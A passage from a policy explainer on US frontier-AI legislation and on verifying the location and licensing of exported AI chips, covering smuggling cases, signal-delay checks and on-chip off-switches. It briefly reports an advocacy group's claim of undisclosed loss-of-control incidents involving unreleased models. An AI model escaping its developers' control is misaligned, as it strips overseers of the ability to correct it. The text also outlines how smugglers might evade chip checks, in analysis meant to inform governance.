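| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulating in Congress | Test, publish, undergo outside review, report incidents | Court order at the Commerce Department's request |
| Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 | In Senate committee | Submit to government testing | No release until the model meets the criteria |

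LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* records the bill's introduction on 23 July 2026. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first, so its supporters will probably have to start again in the new Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wrote the bill with Republican Jay Obernolte, is already revising it and may go ahead without him. Her version would override only less strict state laws, and would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models.

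In September, Senate negotiators worked on a different plan, which would have let the government block the release of an unsafe model and let the company challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported at the end of the month that the talks had stalled. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, then proposed independent audits to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release a model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Democrats will control the Senate from January, so she may soon chair the committee. But President Trump could veto any bill, and in September he said that existing powers were adequate, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh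 requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

The federal government has already stopped models without a licensing law. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Two proposals would define and limit this power. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would be the only way for a federal body to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's draft would bar every agency except the Commerce Department from seeking a suspension.

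### Would prior approval prevent harm?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A full written finding would allow 90 days, and the Secretary could renew the order only with a new finding. The developer could request a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

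A licence would reverse that burden of proof. Suppose experts disagree about whether Rowan's new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. If Rowan needed a licence, it would have to resolve that doubt before release. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could release the model while experts still disagreed, and the Secretary would need evidence of a present or impending catastrophe to stop it. Such evidence may not exist until somebody has misused the model.

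Invented numbers show what is at stake in this choice. Suppose a review delays each model by three months, that the delay costs the developer and its customers $1 billion, and that the review stops four in five dangerous models. If a dangerous model would do $1 billion of damage, which is roughly where the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk begins, the review costs more than it saves even if every model is dangerous. If a dangerous model would cause a pandemic costing $10 trillion, the review pays for itself when just one model in 8,000 is dangerous:

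$1 billion ÷ (0.8 × $10 trillion) = 1/8,000

Two people can therefore agree on how good the tests are and how harmful delay would be, and still disagree about licensing because they imagine different worst cases. The size of the worst case also affects what the law can do afterwards, because no company could pay for the harm from a pandemic. Common Dreams' opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that insurance and compensation funds depend on someone being able to pay for the harm later.

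In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing would be too heavy a burden for the models of the time. They reserved it for cases where evidence suggested a risk of large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra is evidence of such a risk, at least from cyberattacks, so the 2023 conditions for licensing are now much closer to being met.

Requiring approval before release would still miss some of the danger. In a coalition letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complains that companies have not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models. A deployment licence wouldn't have prevented those incidents, because they happened before the developers would have applied for one. Preventing them would take a development licence or rules on internal use. The FRONTIER Act covers internal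 use in its risk reports, assessments and emergency orders.

### The comparison with medicines

Medicines are the usual model for a deployment licence. In the US, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed its trials. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide while she waited for better safety data. The drug was already on sale in West Germany and Britain, where it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Punishing the manufacturer afterwards would not have protected American families in the same way.

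The FDA can rely on trials because side effects occur at a rate that doctors can measure. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate is very probably below 1 in 1,000. Testing an AI model doesn't support that kind of estimate. If 3,000 attempts to get weapons advice from a model all fail, an attacker may still succeed with a trick no tester thought of, and can then reuse it. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that tests for dangerous capabilities were at an early stage and relied too much on the tester's judgement.

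Drug regulators also have more time. The FDA normally aims to decide within ten months of accepting an application for a new kind of drug. Claude Fable 5 had two successors within six months, so a ten-month review would have ended after the model was out of date. A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas developers keep retraining their models and connecting them to new tools. The FRONTIER Act tries to account for such changes by requiring a new public report after a "substantial modification", such as releasing the weights.

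Frontier models differ from drugs mainly in that they can cause harm before release, because they can be stolen or can attack other computers during a test. The rules for dangerous germs are therefore a closer match than drug approval. Anderljung and colleagues cite the US Federal Select Agent Program, under which most people who hold certain pathogens or toxins must register, follow handling rules, undergo security checks and accept inspections, even if they never sell anything. A development licence modelled on this programme would focus on how a company stores and tests its models. Inspectors can check locks, access records and network connections without predicting everything the model might do.

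### Would licences protect the biggest companies?

Critics suspect that large AI companies support licensing because it keeps rivals out. They can point to Altman's testimony and to *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper warns that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggests subsidies to help smaller firms comply.

The cost of paperwork is a weak reason to think licensing would favour established companies if the law covers only companies that have spent $1 billion. Even a $10 million application would add only 1% to that. Delay is a more serious problem. An established company can keep selling last year's model while the regulator examines the new one, but a newcomer with a single model has nothing to sell and must still pay for staff and chips. A fixed deadline for decisions would help newcomers more than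 a subsidy for application costs.

Also, not all of the largest companies are asking for licences now. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only with a judge's approval, and only for a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. In a post that AFP quoted, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. If licensing mainly served incumbents, a leading developer would have little reason to propose something so much milder.

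### Who is able to judge a model?

Lorica asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough. An agency that knows less than the companies it regulates may approve whatever they submit, or delay everything for fear of blame. Anderljung and colleagues recommend hiring technical experts, drawing on independent advice and making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry.

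Money limits how far that can go. A June 2026 draft of the law that became the FRONTIER Act would have given the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A "very large" developer spends at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, averaged over three years. The centre's budget would be at most about 3% of one such company's AI spending.

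The Foundation for American Innovation favours the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers because they would bring in private expertise while the government set the licensing standards. The weakness is that developers would choose their verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and to report to the government at the same time as to the developer, but a verifier known for harsh reports could still lose customers. If the Commerce Department assigned verifiers to developers, it could use the same expertise without giving verifiers that incentive to be lenient.

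## Can the location of an exported chip be verified?

An export licence specifies where a chip may go, but neither the seller nor the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) automatically learns where it ends up. They have relied mainly on buyers' promises and occasional visits. In a newer method, a computer at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the time the chip takes to respond shows the maximum distance it can be from that computer. Congress is close to requiring some form of location check on exported advanced chips, largely because of evidence that smugglers have been taking them to China.

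### How much smuggling is there?

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 working paper by Grunewald and Fist, estimates that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The range is wide because they had no direct count and relied on indirect evidence, such as journalists' reports of particular deals. According to Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, 140,000 chips would be about 6% of China's capacity for running AI models and 10% of its capacity for training them. Higher estimates would raise those shares to 30% and 40%.

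Investigators can trace far fewer chips in public records. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* summarises a September 2026 report by C4ADS, an American nonprofit. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips that travelled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. At about $30,000 a chip, the two findings together cover about 500 chips. But C4ADS counted only chips named in the paperwork, and smugglers have good reason to leave them out. Its largest category was purchases through shell companies, including what C4ADS (2026) calls a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny.

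Criminal cases suggest that a single smuggling scheme can be very large. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, over a scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers. The indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers and passed many of them on to China, and that the conspirators set up non-working copies to show inspectors. It didn't charge Super Micro itself. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* cites a $2.5 billion smuggling case as evidence that current enforcement isn't working. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October American authorities arrested a man accused of sending over $300 million of servers to China with documents for Malaysia and Singapore.

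These cases resemble the usual route Grunewald described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports chips into a third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026, is less settled. El Español, citing Reuters, reports that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange at least $7.5 billion in shipments of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. Eurasia Review's *The Nvidia Affair* reports that Singapore found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence, though the country's wider investigation continues.

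Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. He also said that Nvidia's general counsel had barred sales to Megaspeed after Megaspeed blocked some inspections of shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* dates the ban to June 2025. In November 2025 Huang had told an interviewer that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. But when he spoke to the senators about smuggling in general, he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). He blamed a complicated supply chain and said the leak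 was among "our customers' customers' customer".

If a customer has kept inspectors away from some of the goods, their failure to find proof of smuggling is equally weak evidence of innocence and of guilt. Megaspeed's business may have been legal, since it ran data centres for others and a Chinese company can rent chips in a third country without any smuggling.

The same doubt affects a new kind of evidence from finished models. Before training starts, software fills a model with random-looking numbers, in a pattern that depends partly on the type of chip. The researcher Will Depue found remnants of these patterns in published weights. Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* reports that he identified Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips behind six models from four Chinese companies, and that his method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.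 If he is right, those companies had access to Blackwell chips, but finding out whether the chips were in Shenzhen or in a rented hall in Malaysia requires a check on the chips themselves, because the weights don't show location.

### How a chip identifies itself

A location check works only if the checker knows which chip answered. Modern AI chips can identify themselves by attestation, which means producing a signed statement about their identity or the software they run. The manufacturer puts a secret key, a very long number, into each chip and keeps a matching public key. Nobody has a practical way to work out the secret key from the public one. The chip signs a message with its secret key, and anyone who has the public key can confirm that this chip signed that exact message.

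Chip makers added attestation for commercial reasons. For example, a hospital that processes patient records on rented chips can use it to confirm that the chips are genuine and running the expected software. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that supports mandatory location checks, argues that a software update could extend attestation to verify a chip's location without new hardware.

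### How signal delay limits the distance

Attestation alone doesn't show where a chip is, because a signature made in Shenzhen looks the same as one made in Singapore. Delay-based verification, which some researchers call ping-based location verification, adds a clock:

1. A server at a known place notes the time and sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
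3. The server notes when the answer arrives and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. The server multiplies half the round-trip time by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The random number has to be new each time. Otherwise, somebody could record the chip's answers, leave the recording on a computer near the server and ship the chip to China.

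Suppose a server in Singapore gets a valid answer from a chip after 3 milliseconds. The signal had at most 1.5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light in ordinary optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is within 300 km. A cheat might use a faster link, such as a chain of radio towers, but no signal can travel faster than light in empty space, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip must still be within 450 km. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, and the round trip would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China.

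A smuggler can easily make an answer arrive later, but this only increases the distance that the server calculates. To make the chip look nearer, the smuggler would have to make the answer arrive sooner than physics allows. A smuggler could put an ordinary computer in Singapore and have it pass each random number to a chip in Shenzhen, but the signal would still have to travel about 2,600 km each way, and that round trip takes at least 17 milliseconds.

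A slow answer proves little about where a chip is. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays, so a chip will often look further away than it is. Each millisecond the chip spends signing its answer also adds 150 km to the distance limit, which is calculated at the speed of light. A chip that took 20 milliseconds to sign could therefore appear to be up to 3,000 km away even if it sat next to the server. The server could subtract the usual signing time, but then anyone who found a way to sign faster could make a chip look closer than it was. A better solution is for the chip to answer at once with a very simple calculation and sign a record of the exchange afterwards.

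Using several servers can narrow down the chip's position, since it must be within the distance limit of each one. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned proposal that draws on interviews with seven professors, puts the median error below 100 km. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) adds that tampering with the delays would make the range of possible locations unusually wide, which would be a reason to investigate.

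The precision a location check needs depends on how close the country is to China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip that answered a server there in 3 milliseconds could be up to 450 km away, a range that includes part of southern China. To rule out China, the chip would have to answer in less than 1 millisecond. In Brazil, one server could confirm that chips across most of the country are not in China.

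### What could go wrong?

The method locates the secret key, so it locates the chip only if the key is still inside it. If a smuggler could copy the key out, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer every check while the chip worked in China. Someone who has the chip in a workshop has plenty of time to try, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that such a person may be able to extract keys. They propose recognising a chip by its hardware instead. In small tests, their method recognised previously seen chips with up to 100% accuracy, but a working system would have to tell hundreds of thousands of chips apart.

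The harm from key theft depends on how the key is stolen. If extracting each key takes days of skilled laboratory work and may destroy the chip, smuggling 10,000 chips becomes slow and expensive. But if a firmware flaw lets a program read the key, a smuggler can use the same program on every chip of that model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act: A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling* supports location checks but acknowledges that software checks are easier to fool than hardware ones.

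The checker also needs servers close to the chips. If the nearest server is 1,500 km away, even an honest owner may be unable to prove that the data centre is outside China.

Location verification depends most of all on chips responding to the checking servers. A smuggler can take a chip to China and block its messages to those servers without breaking any cryptography. The checker then learns only that the chip has stopped responding, which also happens when chips break, sit in a warehouse or run in a data centre that its owner has deliberately cut off from the internet. Some proposals would make a chip slow down or stop if it misses its checks, but that is a separate function with its own dangers.

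Location checks are useful even when chips don't answer them. If 20 chips out of 5,000 stop answering over several months, they have probably failed. If 2,000 chips from the same delivery never answer, BIS has their serial numbers and the name of the company that bought them. Without the checks, BIS might not notice the problem for years.

### Inspections and sworn declarations

In a September 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compared ways of locating chips. According to the summary in CSET's *Export Controls*, the two best methods are signal-delay checks and physical inspections, and the former are more cost-effective. CSET concludes that the most effective system would probably combine signal-delay checks with a small number of inspections.

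Inspectors can find chips that are offline, and they can count machines without relying on a secret key. They don't have to look at every chip. Suppose a data centre should have 2,000 chips but has sold 200 of them. An inspector who asks to see 30 chips, picked at random by serial number, will miss the fraud only if all 30 happen to be among the 90% still there:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

The inspector therefore has a 96% chance of finding at least one gap. If the owner has sold only 20 chips, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspector would need to ask for about 300 to reach 95%. Sampling is good at catching the large-scale diversion that matters most but often misses small thefts.

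This calculation assumes that the inspector sees real chips and that the owner has no time to prepare. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes how smugglers can pass audits by displaying replica servers that don't work, which is also what prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. An inspector who only reads labels could miss the replicas, but switching on the servers and having each sampled chip sign a random number would expose them, because a replica has no key. Attestation is therefore useful even for inspections. It doesn't help when the owner refuses entry, as Megaspeed reportedly did, although a refusal can justify ending sales.

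Inspections also require skilled people to travel to sites worldwide. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls inspections effective but labour-intensive. It suggests that BIS could accredit outside auditors to make up for its small staff, though no such system exists yet. Video inspections are cheaper but easier for owners to stage.

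The cheapest check is a sworn declaration, in which the owner states that the chips are where they should be and risks punishment for lying. That risk is real for a large company with property and a reputation to lose, but it hardly exists for a shell company that will close next month, and shell companies do much of the smuggling. A declaration is more useful when it can be tested. If an owner swears that 2,000 chips are in Kuala Lumpur and none of them responds to a server there, BIS has a specific claim to question and perhaps a false statement to prosecute.

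| Check | Best use | How a smuggler could defeat it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn declaration | Putting an owner's claim on record | Lie and dissolve the company | Paperwork |
| Video inspection | Quick look at a low-risk site | Stage the scene | Staff time |
| On-site inspection | Silent or offline chips | Show replicas, move chips between visits or refuse entry | Travel and skilled staff |
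| Signal delay | Regular checks on many connected chips | Copy the key, or keep the chip silent | Servers and software |

Estimates of the cost of signal checks differ, but none is large. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* put a software-only system at less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate that worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Using existing cloud servers might cost less, since a demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips used servers that Google rents out. The upper estimate of $12.5 million is the price of about 400 chips at the $30,000 each that Chinese universities paid, and spread over a million exported chips it is $12.50 per chip per year. Following up on chips that don't respond would probably cost more than the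 signal checks, because it requires staff.

Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* reports that American authorities have also secretly put tracking devices into selected shipments that they considered likely to end up in China. A tracker can reveal a shipment's route and help prosecutors build a case. It can't replace a regular check, because officials have to suspect the shipment beforehand, and the tracker stays with the chips only until somebody finds it.

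### What Nvidia now requires

Three days before Huang testified, Nvidia announced that it would require some customers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool it had introduced in 2025. The tool verifies which chips a customer has and where they are, and the results will be available for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre graphics processors. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still where they should be.

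The new requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States. Megaspeed would have been an obvious candidate, and if the tool had been running there, Nvidia would have had evidence of the chips' location beyond the inspections that Megaspeed allowed. But the rule seems to leave out the distributors and shell companies on the usual smuggling route, which resell chips without running a cloud service. If a smuggler buys from a distributor and never installs the software, Nvidia's records won't show a neocloud with missing chips.

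The tool also still covers only 100,000 processors, fewer than the 140,000 chips that Grunewald and Fist estimated smugglers took into China in 2024. Customers who agreed to use the tool hold most of those processors, so the good results are weak evidence of how well it would work on customers who wanted to cheat.

Nvidia imposed the requirement itself and could relax it when Congress loses interest. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that the company hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what happens to customers who don't comply. Nvidia can punish a neocloud by refusing to sell it more chips, but then Nvidia loses sales. A legal duty would make it harder for Nvidia to overlook a good customer's missing chips.

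### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House a few days later. Under the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable verification of whether the chip has been illegally diverted.

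The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and the options include periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would decide which to require. If it chose audits, a data centre with no internet connection could comply by letting auditors in. The Act doesn't require chips to be able to shut down remotely.

Companies would also have to notify the Commerce Department if a chip's location changed or if they detected it somewhere other than the place named in the licence application, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the duty in the 2025 bill as covering any credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. This reporting duty may matter as much as the technology. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia knew that a customer had blocked inspections, and a reporting duty might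 have required it to tell the government.

The semiconductor industry opposed the bill. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other groups urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider "burdensome" tracking requirements and to order a full review of their technical feasibility first. Supporters reply that chips already have the necessary attestation functions and that Nvidia has said it can build software-based location checks. Nvidia further weakened the feasibility objection when it told its foreign neoclouds to install such software. But a tool that works with willing customers may still fail against smugglers. A review could test this by paying experts to try to steal keys and forge answers.

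Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that smugglers could send location signals through proxy networks or disable them, and that tracking would create new targets for hackers. Proxies can fool systems that rely on a network address or a satellite position, but they can't defeat a limit on the signal's delay, because a proxy can only lengthen the signal's journey. Hoefer is right that smugglers could disable the signals, so the signals need to be backed by inspections. A list of where the world's most powerful chips are would certainly interest a foreign intelligence service. A delay check gives only a rough area, but the registry that goes with it could include street addresses.

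Hoefer also predicts that the burden would fall on honest companies while criminals found other routes. Honest companies will bear some of it, since they will have to explain each broken or disconnected chip. But the figures above suggest that the signals themselves cost little. Smugglers would also have to pay more, either to extract keys or to find buyers willing to run chips that can never safely connect to a checking server.

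The commercial objection is harder to answer. Foreign customers may not want American equipment that reports its position, particularly if they fear it has other hidden functions, and could turn to suppliers such as China's Huawei. Transformer noted in 2025 that Huawei's chips were far behind in quality and volume, which limits how many customers would leave soon, but it is unclear what they would do once Huawei caught up. Nvidia has at least decided it can take this risk with foreign neoclouds.

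Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. An owner who knows the date can bring chips back for the visit or borrow some from another site. The bill's wording allows the Commerce Department to require surprise visits but doesn't oblige it to. Rehman also objects to the one-year deadline, up from 180 days in the 2025 version. Some people called the 180-day deadline unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. That is a good reason to allow time for new hardware, but a poor one for delaying a firmware update that IAPS thought might take as little as six months.

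Chips already abroad are a larger gap. The committee's text applies when a company exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so a chip that reached a Malaysian data centre in 2025 and stays there with the same user appears to fall outside it. Smugglers might pay more for older chips that never had the new checks. The Commerce Department could close part of the gap by asking owners to install the update before they buy anything new, much as Nvidia is now doing.

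Congressional negotiators plan to pass the Chip Security Act in the same annual defence bill as the AI Overwatch Act. The Senate's version of the bill includes a companion text, added by amendment, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 in July. People familiar with the talks over the final text told Eastland that the Chip Security Act had changed very little. She describes it as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so it seems to still allow a choice of methods.

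As of 4 December 2026, it was not yet law. If it becomes law before the end of the year with the one-year deadline intact, the Commerce Department will have until late 2027 to impose the requirement.

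## Could a chip refuse to run without a valid licence?

A location check can show that a chip has left the data centre in Kuala Lumpur where it belongs, but the chip still works for whoever has it. If the chip also needed an operating licence, it would soon stop working for a smuggler who couldn't renew the licence.

Aarne, Fist and Withers argued for such licences in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. They compare the licence to the keys that unlock paid software. Pirates have cracked a great deal of paid software, which suggests that the main difficulty would be stopping people from bypassing the licence.

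### How the licence works

A simple version comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. The issuer, probably a government regulator, has a secret key for signing licences, and the firmware of every chip contains the matching public key. Each licence is a small file that contains the ID of one chip, a licence number and an allowance. The allowance is a number of clock cycles, the ticks that set the chip's pace. The chip then follows these steps:

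1. When it starts up, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the signature fits the issuer's public key, that the chip ID is its own, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the number, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down with every clock cycle.
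5. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it displays an error and does no more work until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. For a chip that ticks 2 billion times a second, that lasts:

10¹⁵ cycles ÷ (2 × 10⁹ cycles per second) = 500,000 seconds ≈ 5.8 days

A chip in constant use would need about 63 of these licences a year, so a data centre with 2,000 chips would need about 126,000. Software could request and install nearly all of them automatically. Petrie counts cycles instead of useful calculations because he only wants to switch chips on or off, and every chip can already count its own cycles.

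The licensing is "offline" in that the chip needs no connection to the issuer. The owner of an isolated data centre could email a list of chip IDs and carry the signed licences into the building on a memory stick. The designs require permission to continue rather than relying on a command to stop, because a smuggler can keep a command from reaching a chip but can't produce a missing licence.

The size of the allowance determines how much a smuggler gets before the chips stop. Suppose someone diverts 10,000 H100 chips, each holding one fresh licence, and runs them at 40% of peak speed:

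10,000 chips × 989.5 × 10¹² operations per second × 0.40 × 500,000 seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a tenth of what outsiders estimate GPT-4's training took. With ten saved licences per chip, the smuggler could do the full amount in two months. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie suggests that the issuer send a chip more licences only after receiving a signed statement from the chip that it has used its old ones.

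A smuggler could also keep applying for licences through a front company in Malaysia and forward the files to chips in Shenzhen. The issuer's signature shows that somebody approved the chip, but not where the chip is. Operating licences therefore depend on location checks or inspections, but they also make those checks more effective. If an inspector finds 200 chips missing, the issuer can stop renewing their licences, and all 200 will stop running within a week unless the smuggler has saved up licences.

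### What existing chips can already do

Petrie based his design on features that Nvidia's H100 appears to have, judging by public documents. The H100 starts only with firmware that carries a valid signature, and has protection against reinstalling older versions. He estimated that developers could build a basic version of the licence check in three months and a more robust one in six, and deliver it as a firmware update to chips already sold.

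Memory is a likely bottleneck, because the chip has to keep a record of the licences it has used that its owner cannot erase. Petrie suggests tiny fuses that the chip can blow but nobody can restore, though a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days. But switching off the chip cancels the rest of the current licence, so a chip that restarted once a week would use up its fuses in less than two years.

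Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it starts and send it to the issuer to be signed. An old permission wouldn't match the new number, so the chip wouldn't need to store anything. However, every restart would require a message to the issuer and a reply.

Some chips already enforce limits for commercial reasons. Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed in 2024 that an unlicensed AI chip drop to 1% of its normal speed. Ansari reports that they likened this to Intel On Demand, under which customers pay to unlock features of a processor they already own. Petrie thinks his licence check would probably be simpler to build than the cryptocurrency-mining limit Nvidia put into some gaming chips in 2021, because the chip wouldn't have to recognise what it was computing. But that limit is a discouraging precedent, because within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that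 removed it from one model, and by 2022 miners had programs that got around it on others.

Tests of anything closer to an operating licence have been modest. In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the start-up Mithril Security demonstrated a scheme that used the security module of an Intel processor to prevent unauthorised use of an AI model (Wired, 2024). The scheme restricted the model, not the hardware, and ran on an ordinary processor rather than an AI chip. In April 2026 Ansari still classed on-chip metering and off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

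| Part of the system | State in April 2026, according to Ansari | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | In the H100 | Protection against an owner with laboratory tools |
| Counters of operations and data traffic | In the H100 | Protection against false readings, and a link to a licence |
| Metering that resists tampering | Needs research and development | Working prototype, probably new silicon |
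| Off-switches built into the circuits | Needs research and development | New silicon |
| Limits on linking chips, built into the chips | Speculative | New silicon, and evidence about which limit would work |
| Large training runs that need several parties' signatures | Speculative | Prototype, and rules for a party that doesn't respond |

The existing counters would be the cheapest basis for a meter. But engineers designed them to find faults, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers this approach the weakest against someone trying to cheat.

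### Building the switch into the circuits

If a chip's firmware has only one licence check, an attacker only has to defeat that check. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes thousands of separate checks instead. Each would sit in a small "security block" that controls a simple but necessary task, such as adding numbers or directing data to the right part of the chip. When a block's allowance ran out, it would stop doing its task and the chip's results would be useless. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to get past most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

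Each block would contain about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The blocks would store only the issuer's public key, so an attacker who examined one under a microscope would find no secret to copy. Their allowance would also fall to zero whenever the chip lost power, including when a smuggler unplugged it for shipping.

Ansari suspects that 40,000 transistors per block is too few. Makers of bank cards and payment terminals have learned that protecting a small circuit from physical attack takes extra space, power and design work, and he thinks Petrie's estimate leaves most of that out. If each block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would still take up only 2.5% of the chip. It may be harder to fit them into a crowded design without slowing the chip or introducing faults that stop honest customers' chips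 from working.

The blocks also have to send out their random numbers, which Petrie estimates at about 10 kilobytes per chip. That is a small amount, but a company that has cut its data centre off from the internet to protect its model weights may not want any random-looking data to leave, since it can't easily tell whether the data contains something secret.

Another proposal, by Petrie and colleagues, puts the controls in a separate processor inside a sealed case. All data going to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which would erase its secrets or disable the chip if somebody opened the case. Engineers could concentrate their defences on one case, but an attacker who got past them would defeat the whole system. Nobody has yet published how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

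CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. Ansari cites the same authors' estimate that it would take another four years before enough of the chips in use had the new features. If the companies started in January 2027, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and early 2035. A firmware licence could be used during part of that wait, and Petrie designed his so that the same licence files and approval process would work with later hardware.

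### How secure would it have to be?

An operating licence needs at least three kinds of protection. First, owners must not be able to install firmware that lacks the licence check, including old versions that the manufacturer once signed. Second, the issuing body must keep its licence-signing key secret, and the manufacturer must do the same with its firmware-signing key, because anyone who has that key can produce firmware that the chip accepts as genuine but that ignores licences. Third, the chip must withstand an owner who opens it up or tampers with its meter.

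Current AI chips are weakest against physical attack, because their security features are designed to protect a cloud customer's data from other customers and from the cloud company's staff. With an operating licence, the attacker may be the chip's owner, who can spend months working on it in a workshop. Kulp and colleagues wrote that the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Researchers have also repeatedly broken into the secure areas of ordinary processors, sometimes by measuring side effects such as power use and sometimes by provoking errors.

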